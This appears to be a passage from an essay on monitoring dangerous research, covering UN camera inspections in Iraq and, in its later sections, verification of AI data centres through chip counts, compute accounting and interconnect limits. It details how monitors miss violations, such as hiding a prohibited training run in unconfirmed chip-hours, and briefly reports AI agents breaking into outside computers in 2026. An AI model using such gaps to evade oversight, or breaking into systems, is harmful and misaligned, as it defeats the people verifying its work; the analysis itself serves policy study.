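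If a laboratory acquired a new kind of DNA synthesiser under these rules, it would hold legal title to the machine, but the agency would control it and check each order before running it. The DNA would carry a tag because a tagged machine made it, and so would any virus made from that DNA. Researchers could go home or work with older equipment without anyone watching them.

If the scheme worked, technological progress would give an attacker little extra power. An attacker who used tagged tools would make tagged products, and so would still be under control. Building advanced technology without those tools would require recreating much of an industry, which takes more coordination than terrorist groups have managed.

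The proposal acknowledges that the scheme would make the agency very powerful and could make advanced technology slow and expensive to use. The scheme would also fail if the agency did not understand what a requested use would lead to. The proposed remedies rely on further progress. AI might automate the agency's routine decisions and make it easier to keep the agency under democratic control, and manufacturers might build limits into some machines so that owners could keep the machines.

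Controlling objects works better for AI hardware than for biology. Making the most advanced chips takes large factories and many skilled people, so a secret chip industry would be hard to hide. A biologist might need only a small room. Pathogens also copy themselves, so someone who takes a sample out of a controlled laboratory can grow more of it with basic equipment. The cut-off date is another problem. Scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus before 2016, so a rule that exempts all older technology would leave some existing pandemic risks untouched, unless it made exceptions for particular biological materials and equipment.

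### Monitoring laboratories or key domains

Ebright came close to proposing that all dangerous laboratories be monitored when he argued for cameras in BSL-3 laboratories. Worldwide, such monitoring would cover at least the 3,625 BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in the 2025 count. That is a tiny number compared with the eight billion people that monitoring everyone would cover, but regulators would first have to find most of these laboratories.

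If monitoring covered only a key domain such as BSL-4 laboratories, the monitoring body would have about a hundred sites instead of thousands, so it could afford better cameras and more expert reviewers. The 34 governments that host BSL-4 laboratories would also agree on common rules more easily than the 149 with BSL-3 laboratories, although a few of the 34 might be the least willing to accept foreign inspectors.

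Monitoring a few sites also intrudes on fewer people, and far less than filming them at home would. The staff of a BSL-4 laboratory have chosen an unusual job, have usually passed security checks, and are not filmed after they leave work. Monitoring would still burden them, and Gronvall, the biosecurity specialist, expected it to drive good scientists elsewhere.

Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent. Nielsen writes that Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, believed a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium. But plutonium is very hard to make, and governments control its distribution. According to Bostrom, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. Control over one scarce material has therefore protected the world even though much of the knowledge has spread. Biology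 has no equivalent material, since many pathogens occur in nature and a small sample can grow into a large one.

In *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, Leong (2020) suggested monitoring everyone but only for threats above a certain scale, ignoring lesser crimes. A student of information science replied that governments would soon want to use the system against ordinary terrorism too, and that targeted measures were more promising. The student compared these measures to gun control. US gun dealers must keep sales records for at least 20 years, and companies that sell synthetic biology products or DNA equipment could keep similar records of their customers.

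The student did not expect this to work for cyber weapons, because people can write them on almost any computer and nearly all computer owners are harmless. In a good key domain, the dangerous activity must depend on something that few people have and few need for other purposes. The largest collections of AI chips may meet this condition, but ordinary laptops do not.

Leong accepted that limited systems work reasonably well for guns, but suspected they would fail once one person could kill tens of thousands or millions instead of a hundred. A gun control system can fail many times and still save lives overall. If a monitoring system failed even once to stop a pandemic pathogen, the deaths could outnumber all the lives it had saved.

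Choosing which domain to monitor is difficult even if nobody tries to evade the rules. BSL-4 laboratories would be the easiest to monitor because they are few, wealthy and already have many cameras, but they carry only a small share of the risk if Ebright was right to worry more about BSL-3 laboratories. A better domain might be experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, wherever they take place, but a regulator would have to find out about each experiment before it could monitor it.

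### How much risk would remain?

A simple formula combines these difficulties. Suppose monitored sites carry a share c of total risk. Monitoring cuts the risk there by a fraction r, but a fraction m of the removed risk reappears elsewhere, for example because people move dangerous work to laboratories without cameras. Total risk then falls by a fraction c × r × (1 − m).

If the monitored sites carry 60% of the total risk, monitoring halves the risk there, and 30% of the benefit is lost as risk moves elsewhere, total risk falls by 21% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7). If no risk moved, it would fall by 30%. All the values in the table are assumptions chosen to show the effect of each one, and nobody has measured them for real laboratories.

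| Assumed case | Share of risk covered (c) | Cut at covered sites (r) | Share of cut that moves (m) | Net cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-chosen key domain | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 21% |
| Badly chosen or outdated domain | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10.5% |
| Most of the risk moves elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Many more laboratories, each monitored less well | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 21.6% |

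The first and last cases give almost the same result. Covering more laboratories leaves fewer places for dangerous work to move to, but the monitoring body then has less money and fewer experts for each laboratory. Supporters of monitoring only key domains in effect assume that a large r is worth more than a large c, and without measurements it is hard to say whether they are right.

Laboratories missing from the regulator's list reduce c. A better register would add those that nobody has asked to register, but not those whose operators want to conceal their work. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought biological weapons, and such a group would have no reason to apply for a licence. Finding concealed laboratories takes intelligence work, tips from the public, supplier records and ordinary inspections of premises. Cameras at declared sites can help only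 indirectly, by making it harder to remove samples from those sites.

New discoveries can also reduce c. Nielsen imagines a planet whose air is mostly carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, so the inhabitants would have no reason to regulate it. Yet a hot enough spark, with a little oxygen, might start a fire that spread across the planet, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen did only basic checks on the chemistry, but the example shows how a list of key domains can omit a danger because nobody yet understands the science behind it.

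Regulators can make a list of key domains last longer by defining each domain by its consequences, as the US research policy of July 2026 does, instead of naming particular pathogens. A new virus would then fall under the rules as soon as someone recognised that it could be dangerous. However, this approach leads to more arguments about what belongs on the list, and it relies on researchers to foresee where their own work might lead.

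Ebright and Gronvall disagreed about the value of r in 2008, and it is still disputed because almost nobody has tested it. It also depends on who does the monitoring. If an institution running a forbidden project controls the cameras, r could be close to zero for that project, however good the equipment. Advocates of mutual transparency would say the same of a government that monitors itself.

The last value, m, probably varies with the kind of failure. Accidents are unplanned, so their risk moves to unmonitored laboratories only if the work moves there, for instance because a scientist who dislikes being filmed changes jobs. An insider planning a theft has a much stronger reason to look for an unmonitored laboratory, but may not be able to get a job in one or find the same pathogen there. An institution or a state can build a new site. Displacement is therefore likely to be smallest for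 accidents and largest for states, and a rule that works well against accidents could do little against a secret weapons programme.

Moving the work could even increase total risk. If strict monitoring drove a project from a well-run BSL-4 laboratory to one with poor training and equipment, the same experiment would become more dangerous, and the move might add more risk at the new site than monitoring had removed from the old one. In the formula, m would then be greater than 1 and the net cut would be negative. Countries could limit this by adopting similar rules at the same time, and funders could refuse to pay for the work in unmonitored laboratories. Neither measure would affect a self-funded project in a country outside the agreement.

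Bostrom's supporters could accept the 21% and still think it far too little if they expect many attacks. Suppose that attacks happen independently and that, without monitoring, the world should expect n successful ones over some period. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e⁻ⁿ. If n is 0.1, the chance is 9.5%, and cutting n by 21% reduces it to 7.6%, which would be well worth doing if each attack could kill millions. If n is 10, the chance is 99.995%, and the same cut reduces it only to about 99.96%.

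Supporters of monitoring only key domains assume, roughly, that only a few people can start a pandemic and most of them work in known laboratories. Universal surveillance is meant for a situation in which thousands of people have the means and monitoring laboratories would miss nearly all of them. Nielsen thinks much of the disagreement depends on whether cheap, simple methods of causing a catastrophe remain to be discovered. He found that some people instinctively answer yes, some instinctively answer no, and others would rather not engage with the question.

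## What can a camera establish in a biology laboratory?

How far monitoring reduces the risk at a laboratory (r in the formula above) depends partly on how much of a dangerous act a camera can record. Footage is good evidence about people and large objects. It can show who was in a room and when, who opened a freezer, whether a worker wore gloves and kept a tube inside a ventilated cabinet, and whether anyone was running a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes in bulk.

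Video is poor evidence of which microbes a laboratory is working with, or why. A harmless strain and a dangerous mutant of it may differ by only a few letters of genetic sequence, and they look the same in a tube.

The United Nations (1995) summarised Iraq's recent account of its biological weapons work at a site called Al Salman, which inspectors had not yet verified. According to this account, staff ran a 150-litre fermenter five or six times early in 1989 to grow *Bacillus subtilis*, a mostly harmless bacterium that weapons researchers use as a stand-in for anthrax. Around March, they began growing anthrax in the same fermenter. A camera above it would have filmed much the same work before and after the change. Even a laboratory test of the first batches would not have shown their purpose, because many ordinary researchers also grow *B. subtilis*.

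### The UN cameras in Iraq

No camera was filming that tank in 1989, but in 1995 Iraq became the main historical test of video monitoring in biology. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made long-term monitoring part of the formal cease-fire, according to UNSCOM's *Ongoing Monitoring and Verification* (1999). The Council had set up UNSCOM, the UN Special Commission, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM's monitoring was meant to ensure that Iraq did not rebuild them in the factories and laboratories it was allowed to keep. The Council approved the monitoring plan in October 1991, but Iraq did not accept it until November 1993.

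UNSCOM's inspectors could arrive unannounced at any site in Iraq, declared or not, and Iraq had no right to refuse them. They could take documents and samples, interview staff, photograph equipment, fly over the country and install cameras. Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, called this the most intrusive international inspection system ever put into practice. His *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996) gives the fullest account of how it worked.

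The Baghdad Monitoring and Verification Centre was the hub of UNSCOM's camera network in Iraq. According to Tucker's 1995 article *Remote Monitoring of Dual-Capable Biological Facilities in Iraq*, more than a hundred remote-controlled cameras had been collecting pictures for analysis at the centre since January of that year. UNSCOM had put them in places that Iraq could have used to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or long-range missiles. A typical installation at a missile site had one or more cameras, a recorder, a transmitter and sometimes a sensor that triggered the recording. Staff in Baghdad could watch live, and they collected the tapes from missile sites at least every 30 days for closer study.

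Few of the cameras were at biological sites. In October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites and had 22 cameras at three of them. A later count of 30 cameras at seven sites, in Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000), combines chemical and biological facilities. The 79 sites included 35 research institutes and universities, eight diagnostic laboratories, five vaccine or drug plants, and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, listed because their equipment could also grow weapons agents. Only five of the 79 were known at the time to have played a significant part in the weapons programme.

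UNSCOM relied mainly on methods other than cameras. Its biological team made more than 150 visits in the six months to October 1995, most of them without notice. UNSCOM also kept lists of dual-use equipment and required Iraq to report any purchase, transfer or alteration of it. By 1998, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, Iraq was submitting declarations for 91 biological sites, and a team of 11 inspectors was tracking 1,335 tagged pieces of equipment. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994) had stated at the outset that no single element of the system could provide confidence on its own.

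### How inspectors exposed Al Hakam

One of the three filmed sites was Al Hakam, a fermentation plant in the desert about 80 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. Iraq had built it to produce biological weapons but claimed that it made a bacterial pesticide and a protein supplement for animal feed. According to the United Nations (2005), Iraq had kept its location and purpose so secret that foreign intelligence services did not recognise it as a weapons site before the war, and the coalition therefore did not bomb it.

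Inspectors who walked through Al Hakam still disagreed about what it was, and Iraq later admitted to making thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin there. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, cites an inspection report which concluded that the plant could not make such weapons because it lacked the proper containment, and that UNSCOM already knew everything of importance about Iraq's biological work. Tucker writes that many inspectors took the lack of containment as evidence against weapons production because they assumed that anyone making anthrax would protect the workers and the surrounding area.

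Protective measures such as masks and gloves are among the things a camera shows best, but their absence can mean either that the work is harmless or that the employer is reckless, and a reviewer could easily misjudge which. Yang (2014), a Chinese microbiologist who served with UNSCOM, recalls in *Biological Inspections in Iraq* that in 1998 inspectors found a senior Iraqi scientist working with *B. subtilis* at an open bench without a mask or gloves. A colleague said they never used such protection for that procedure. Yang concluded that inspectors should not assume foreign scientists would refuse to do dangerous work in conditions the inspectors themselves would reject.

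The case against Al Hakam came largely from a material balance that UNSCOM drew up in autumn 1994 for growth medium, the nutrient on which laboratories and factories grow bacteria. A material balance compares how much of a substance a country has acquired with how much it has used or still holds. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988 alone. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tonnes, which left 17 tonnes unexplained.

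Iraq replied that it had bought the medium for hospitals to use in diagnosing infections, and that the missing part had gone to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots after the war. But by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, the 1988 purchase would have lasted at least 195 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five. Medium also spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals buy it in packages of a kilogram or less, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The purchase also left out the types that hospitals use most and consisted of types suitable for growing anthrax.

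The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives somewhat different totals, with 42 tonnes imported before 1991 and 20 missing. It summarises a 2022 paper by Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who launched and managed UNSCOM's biological monitoring. The totals may differ because Tucker's covers only 1988. The difference does not affect the argument, because eight years of hospital use at the highest rate Iraq declared would explain only 1.6 tonnes.

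The equipment was also wrong for the declared products. The pesticide line had a spray dryer, a machine that turns liquid into powder. Its powder would have been too fine to settle on crops, but the right size to hang in the air and reach deep into people's lungs. Film could have shown the dryer running, but an engineer had to work out the particle size from the dryer's specifications. Iraq's staff list declared only ten scientists in its biological programme, and UNSCOM analysts noticed that it had almost no middle managers between the leaders and the technicians. They eventually identified more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

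UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995. Iraq denied them until 1 July, when it admitted to an offensive programme and to production at Al Hakam but still denied having put the agents into weapons. It gave up that denial in August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. UNSCOM blew up the Al Hakam plant in June 1996.

The cameras did little to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq produced its anthrax at Al Hakam in 1989 and 1990, years before UNSCOM installed a camera there, and analysts drew up their material balance shortly before the camera network began operating. The evidence that exposed the programme came from other people's files and from the design of its machines.

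### What the cameras added

The clearest success for UNSCOM's cameras came at a missile plant. Iraq had bought machines for banned missiles and would have to destroy them, and in April 1995 UNSCOM told it to stop using them. Workers kept using the machines to make parts for other missiles, which UNSCOM discovered mainly through its cameras. Iraq tried to delay destroying the machines but finished by the end of July.

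This was an ideal task for a camera. UNSCOM knew which machines to film, they were too large to move unnoticed, and nobody was allowed to use them. Film of one running therefore proved a breach, whatever it was making. The nearest equivalents in biology would be a fermenter that a laboratory had agreed to shut down or a freezer that nobody should open. Film is much harder to interpret where work is allowed to continue. The inspection team that Yang served on in 1998 studied the videos to see who came and went, where the dual-use equipment was and how staff were operating it, and found nothing seriously out of order. This was some reassurance, but *B. subtilis* and anthrax would have looked the same on film.

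Cameras may also have helped deter Iraq from restarting banned biological work between 1995 and 1998. Kraatz-Wadsack concludes that the monitoring system as a whole deterred Iraq, since no evidence of such work in those years has emerged. She is defending a system she ran, but UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, reports that Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis also described the inspections as a deterrent. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* adds that Iraq resumed banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country.

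None of this evidence isolates the effect of the cameras. Iraq was also under economic sanctions, a surveillance aircraft regularly photographed it, and inspectors living in Baghdad could arrive unannounced at any site on any day. If Iraq had wanted to restart its programme away from the cameras, it had 76 other declared biological sites to choose from, besides any it had concealed.

Kraatz-Wadsack ranks unannounced inspection by knowledgeable people as the most powerful tool, particularly when the inspectors live in the country, because it raises the chance of catching banned work early at any site, whereas a camera covers only the place where it is installed. An inspector can also follow up a suspicion on the spot. UNSCOM's teams sometimes found vials in Iraqi freezers with the right species on the label but the wrong catalogue number for the strain. Inspectors who had never worked in a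 laboratory tended to find this sinister, but those who had knew that every laboratory makes clerical errors, and they asked the staff how the mistake had happened. If doubts remained, they could grow the contents to identify them, which they could not have done from film.

Surprise visits sometimes failed too. Iraqi agents bugged inspectors' hotel rooms, tapped their telephones and planted an interpreter in UNSCOM, so some teams reached a suspect site to find it already cleaned out. Visits are also short. Yang says that a factory can switch from banned production to making ordinary drugs within 48 hours, and a camera would at least record that people had rearranged the equipment between visits. *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, concludes that remote monitoring can build confidence but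 cannot guarantee that nothing prohibited is happening or replace trained inspectors on site.

The monitoring ended in December 1998. IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999) reports that the inspectors left shortly before American and British forces began four days of missile attacks on Iraq, which then refused to let them return. In August 2000 the CIA reported that Iraq had dismantled the video system. Inspectors did not resume work until November 2002, nearly four years after they left.

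### Why Iraq is a poor model for voluntary monitoring

UNMOVIC itself doubted that a power to go anywhere at any time would be a model for later inspections. Iraq had accepted it after losing a war, and the Security Council could back it with force. In July 1992, Iraqi officials blocked a search of the Agriculture Ministry for 17 days and gave way only when the Council threatened military action. A laboratory that has volunteered for monitoring can withdraw, and a government in a treaty can insist on advance notice or keep inspectors out of rooms it says contain commercial secrets. Governments spent six years negotiating inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001.

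Yang is more optimistic and argues that inspectors could use many of the same methods under the convention by working with the host country. He admits that advance notice would give a cheating state time to hide things, but notes that Iraq also had plenty of time and UNSCOM still found enough to force a confession. However, he underrates how much UNSCOM's success depended on persistence. Its biological team went to Al Hakam more than 20 times in six months, and few governments would agree to so many visits to one factory by inspectors who already suspected it.

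Cooperation does help, because an honest operator can supply an accurate list of its equipment and explain oddities before they lead to accusations. UNMOVIC points out that South Africa and Libya admitted their past weapons programmes and invited inspectors in, and other countries accepted their declarations. Iraq had lied so often that by the end hardly anyone would have believed it even when it told the truth. Voluntary monitoring is therefore likely to work best for laboratories that want to prove their good conduct and worst for the few that inspectors most want to see.

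A national regulator has more power over laboratories than a treaty body, though less than UNSCOM had. It can make cameras and unannounced visits a condition of a laboratory's licence and close a laboratory that refuses. Regulators could therefore use much of UNSCOM's monitoring system in Iraq to guard against accidents, insiders and rogue institutions, though not to reassure other countries.

Scale is another difficulty. Iraq was making thousands of litres of its agents, whereas someone working with a pandemic virus might need only a small tube. The growth medium for such work could go unnoticed in a laboratory's normal waste, so UNSCOM's best method would probably have missed it.

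### Records that fill the gaps

Monitors can fill some of the gaps in video by comparing it with other records. BSL-4 laboratories in the United States, for example, compare video with freezer lock records. The table lists the main kinds of record, including some that monitors could collect from outside the laboratory.

| Record | What it adds to film | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of stored samples | The name and quantity of what should be in the freezer | False labels, and organisms that someone has grown from a small amount |
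| Access log for doors and freezers | A name and an exact time | What the person did inside, or whether someone borrowed a pass |
| Orders for synthetic DNA | The exact genetic sequence that a customer bought | Organisms from nature, or samples the laboratory already had |
| Instrument logs | Settings, running times and sometimes a sequence that the machine has read | Work done by hand or on unconnected equipment |
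| Cloud-laboratory logs | Every instruction that a customer sent to the machines | What was really in a tube that the customer supplied |
| Samples of exhaust air | Biological evidence that an organism has escaped into the ventilation | Organisms that never become airborne, including a stolen vial |

A camera cannot show the sequence of a piece of DNA, which is one of its worst weaknesses, but orders for synthetic DNA can help. A company that makes DNA to order has to know the sequence and can compare it with those of known pathogens before shipping. The order does not show what the laboratory later built, however. A vaccine developer may also have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a reviewer would still need the project's approval documents to decide whether an order was suspicious.

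Instrument logs provide more direct evidence of an experiment than video does. A DNA sequencer records the sequence it has read, which may identify an organism that cannot be recognized on video. An incubator or fermenter can record its temperature and how long it ran. These files are much smaller than video, and a computer can search them without interpreting images.

The most complete log of this kind comes from a cloud laboratory, a centre full of automated instruments that customers control over the internet, often without visiting. The machines act only on instructions, so the operator has a step-by-step record of the experiment and can review the plan before it starts. However, the log may record that a robot moved a tenth of a millilitre from one tube to another and still be wrong about what the tube contained. To find out, the operator has to test the sample when it arrives.

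These records are more useful when compared. Suppose film shows a technician at a freezer at nine in the evening and her pass opened the lock, but the inventory shows no withdrawal and nobody had scheduled an experiment. None of these facts is suspicious by itself, but together they justify a question the next morning, and perhaps a count of the vials. If the inventory does show a withdrawal, and ten minutes later an incubator starts up at the temperature required for the approved experiment, the reviewer can usually move on.

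The value of a record depends on who keeps it as well as what it contains. Iraq falsely told UNSCOM that it had destroyed the documents on its weapons programmes, but it could not destroy the sales records of foreign companies. For the same reason, a monitor investigating an institution's director would learn more from the records of a DNA supplier or cloud laboratory operator than from an inventory written by the director's own staff. An accident investigator can usually trust internal records, since honest staff have little reason to falsify them, although staff may have filled them in carelessly.

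### Sampling the air

The case for air sampling comes from the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which killed 64 people. The United States blamed a weapons plant there, while the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin did not admit to the secret weapons programme until 1992.

Film from inside the plant would have done little to settle the question. Anthrax spores in the air are invisible, so footage of the leak could have looked like a normal working day, apart perhaps from someone servicing the ventilation. An air sampler could have caught the spores. It continuously draws exhaust air through a filter or a liquid. A laboratory later tests the filter or liquid for DNA from particular organisms, or tries to grow them from it. Changing the filter every few hours would also have shown roughly when the leak began. A positive result might have led doctors to give antibiotics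 to people downwind before they fell ill, and anthrax in the exhaust would have been very hard to reconcile with the story about meat.

High-containment laboratories filter their exhaust, and a sampler can sit before or after the filters. A sampler after the filters should find nothing dangerous, so a positive result would mean that something had failed. A sampler before the filters would pick up more traces of the staff's work, which could help an inspector look for undeclared organisms, but it would also produce many positives from permitted work and reveal more about confidential research.

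Air sampling has weaknesses that would have mattered at Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government would have owned both the sampler and the laboratory that tested the filters, so foreign governments would have had to trust the Soviet results or obtain filters of their own. A test for known organisms may also miss a new one. If technicians analyse filters only once a week, the results will come too late to protect people living nearby, although they will still help investigators.

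UNSCOM's work in Iraq did not really test the method for biology. UNSCOM installed automatic air samplers, 23 of them at 15 sites according to Nextgov, but they collected chemicals. Its biological inspectors took few samples, Yang writes, in part because analysis was slow and expensive and UNSCOM had to send the samples to laboratories abroad. His team recommended that UNSCOM set up its own laboratory. UNSCOM agreed and bought the equipment, but Iraq stopped cooperating before the laboratory could open.

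### Who would watch all the film?

UNSCOM's biological team had 22 cameras in 1995, but a national programme could have thousands. If a regulator monitored 60 laboratories with 50 cameras each, the 3,000 cameras would produce 72,000 hours of video a day. Even if one person could watch ten screens at once, the regulator would need 300 people on duty at all times, and most of them would be watching empty rooms.

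Software could review the film first and pass anything unusual to a person. If it raised one false alarm for every 100 hours of film, it would raise 720 false alarms a day across 72,000 hours of film. If a person needed ten minutes to dismiss each one, this would take 120 hours of work a day, or the full eight-hour shifts of 15 people.

The reviewers might also stop taking alarms seriously. If the 60 laboratories together had one real breach a week and the software caught 80% of breaches, only about one alarm in 6,300 would be real. For one alarm in ten to be real, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about one per 70,000 hours of film, a 700-fold reduction.

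A headline accuracy figure for such software can therefore mislead. A program that correctly passes 99% of harmless one-minute clips would still wrongly flag about 43,000 of the 4.32 million clips that the 60 laboratories would generate each day. The assumed rate of one false alarm in 100 hours already requires the program to pass about 99.98% of harmless clips. A useful test would run the software for weeks on film of ordinary work and report false alarms per hour and the share of breaches it caught. Clips in which actors make obvious mistakes would be a much easier test than real laboratory work, where a colleague's back may block the camera's view of a mistake.

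Software can check an object's shape or state more easily than it can check a procedure. In 1994 UNSCOM measured and photographed the missiles that Iraq was allowed to keep, partly so that computers could help process the film from its cameras. A missile has a fixed shape, which a program can compare with a reference picture. A program could similarly check whether a freezer door is open or a worker has put on gloves. Recognising that a scientist has left out a step is harder, because it requires following the whole procedure and knowing which variations are acceptable. Software also cannot identify an organism if the film does not show what it is.

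The alternative is to review only a sample of the footage. Suppose a reviewer watches a random 5% of working sessions and has a 50% chance of recognising a breach in a session that contains one. The chance of catching a breach that happens once is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. If the same person repeats the breach in 40 sessions, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%. The table shows how these chances change with other assumed values.

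| Sessions reviewed | Chance of recognising the breach | Caught if it happens once | Caught if it happens 5 times | Caught if it happens 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 12% | 64% |
| 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 21% | 84% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 18% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 41% | 99% |

Random review can therefore find bad habits, such as a technician regularly skipping a disinfection step, but it is likely to miss a theft, which might take only one visit to one freezer. In its 2014 trial, the CDC avoided this problem by having a supervisor check every recording before a sample could leave, but that was practical only because each recording covered a single short procedure.

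The 64% is probably also too optimistic, because it was calculated as if each review were an independent chance to notice the breach. Suppose half of all breaches are obvious to any reviewer, and the other half, such as growing a forbidden strain with perfect technique, look like normal work to all of them. The average chance of recognition is still 50%, but the chance of catching a breach repeated 40 times falls to about 44%, and no number of repetitions could raise it above 50%.

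A regulator can improve these odds by using the other records to decide which film to watch. Suppose reviewers looked for mismatches between freezer logs, inventories and work schedules, and this made a session with a breach five times as likely to be reviewed. The chance of catching a single breach would rise from 2.5% to 12.5% with no more viewing time. This would help most against an insider who has to open a particular freezer or use a particular machine, and least when the institution itself had approved the work and made sure that all its records agreed.

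## What can be monitored in an AI laboratory?

A camera in a biology laboratory can film the place where something dangerous could happen, but in an AI laboratory the dangerous act is a computation, which an engineer can start from home by typing a command. Starting a forbidden training run looks the same on video as starting a permitted one, and the two might differ by only one line in a settings file.

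Filming a researcher's screen would show more of the work, but the reviewer would have to understand the code as well as the researcher does. The company's computers also store the researcher's commands as text, which software can search far more easily than video.

People also do less of the work than they used to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an 11-week review of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers remained in control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside organisations' computers in 2026. Monitoring therefore has to cover what the computers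 do as well as what the staff do.

### What cameras can do in a data centre

Cameras are more useful around the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to ensure that declared chips stay there. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes advanced AI will probably kill everyone if developers keep building it under current conditions. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper adds that inspectors could examine the chips for tampering. None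 of this needs new technology, so governments could begin almost immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

Cameras suit this task, as they suited monitoring Iraq's idle missile machines, because most of the time nothing should happen. If film showed someone wheeling out a server, inspectors would have reason to ask why. Technicians do replace broken parts, so inspectors would need repair records to compare with the film.

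The footage shows only what changed after inspectors counted the chips. If they missed a room full of chips on their first visit, perfect footage of the other rooms would not correct the mistake. A reliable count therefore depends on knowing how many chips a country has acquired, including any smuggled ones.

Cameras can also help protect other instruments. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes devices that would check the work of a rival country's data centre. Inspectors would continuously monitor the site's perimeter, the wiring of their own devices, who enters and which machines those people touch. Cankaya considers this necessary because seals and similar protections alone are unlikely to stop a government's best engineers.

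An inspector who knows that all 10,000 declared chips are in place still cannot tell from video what they are computing. Most chips that can run a finished AI system (inference) can also train a new one. The inspector therefore needs workload verification, a check on what computation the chips have performed.

### Checking what the chips computed

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The operator logs what its chips did, and inspectors check the log. The operator must then show that the unexplained hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

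A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 95% of them were used, 360,000 remain unconfirmed. A prohibited run that needed 1,000 chips for 60 days would take 1.44 million chip-hours, four times as many. An operator could still hide it in the unconfirmed hours of four such data centres over one month, or of one over four months, so inspectors would have to add up unconfirmed hours across sites and over time.

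Inspectors can check an entry in the log by repeating part of the computation. The operator gives them a copy of the model from some point during training, and the code and data for the next stretch. Inspectors run that stretch on other chips and compare the result with the copy the operator originally saved at the end of it. Identical chips do not always give identical results, so both sides have to control for small differences.

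Repeating everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so inspectors would check a random sample of entries. If a fraction f of the entries are false and every false entry fails the check, the chance of finding at least one false entry in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If one entry in 1,000 were false, 1,000 checks would give a 63% chance of finding one, and 3,000 checks would give a 95% chance. If one in 100,000 were false, inspectors would need about 300,000 checks for a 95% chance.

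Random checks work better for computations than for laboratory film, where a reviewer may watch a breach without recognising it. Rerunning a computation from a false description should normally give a different result. The check is weaker if the description is true but the purpose is forbidden, for example when someone uses an approved model to plan a fraud. Inspectors would then have to judge what the text means.

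Re-running also requires access to the operator's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak them, but they admit that such a data centre would be hard to build.

Inspectors could monitor the machines from outside by measuring how much power they draw or how much data they exchange. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would work against a government trying to disguise its activity. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data with one another at high speed, but their link to the outside is only fast enough to send text to users and too slow for them to take part efficiently in a large training run.

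Chips training a model together have to keep sharing corrections to it. If a model has 100 billion adjustable numbers and each correction takes two bytes, a full exchange is 200 gigabytes, while a thousand-word answer to a user is only a few kilobytes. Over a link that carries one gigabit a second, the exchange would take about 27 minutes, and 10,000 exchanges would take 185 days. If researchers found a way to train while exchanging a hundredth as much data, those 10,000 exchanges would take less than two days. Any limit on connections would need revising as training methods improved.

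### Six ways to catch a violation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines these methods with several that rely on people. The study is based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 18 experts, and it covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A government would have to verify that its rival's declared computing followed the rules and that the rival had no undeclared computing at known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of verification.

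| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | The chip records traces of its own activity | Existing chips may be too insecure, and governments may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, for comparison with the log | Researchers have not solved the technical problems |
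| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
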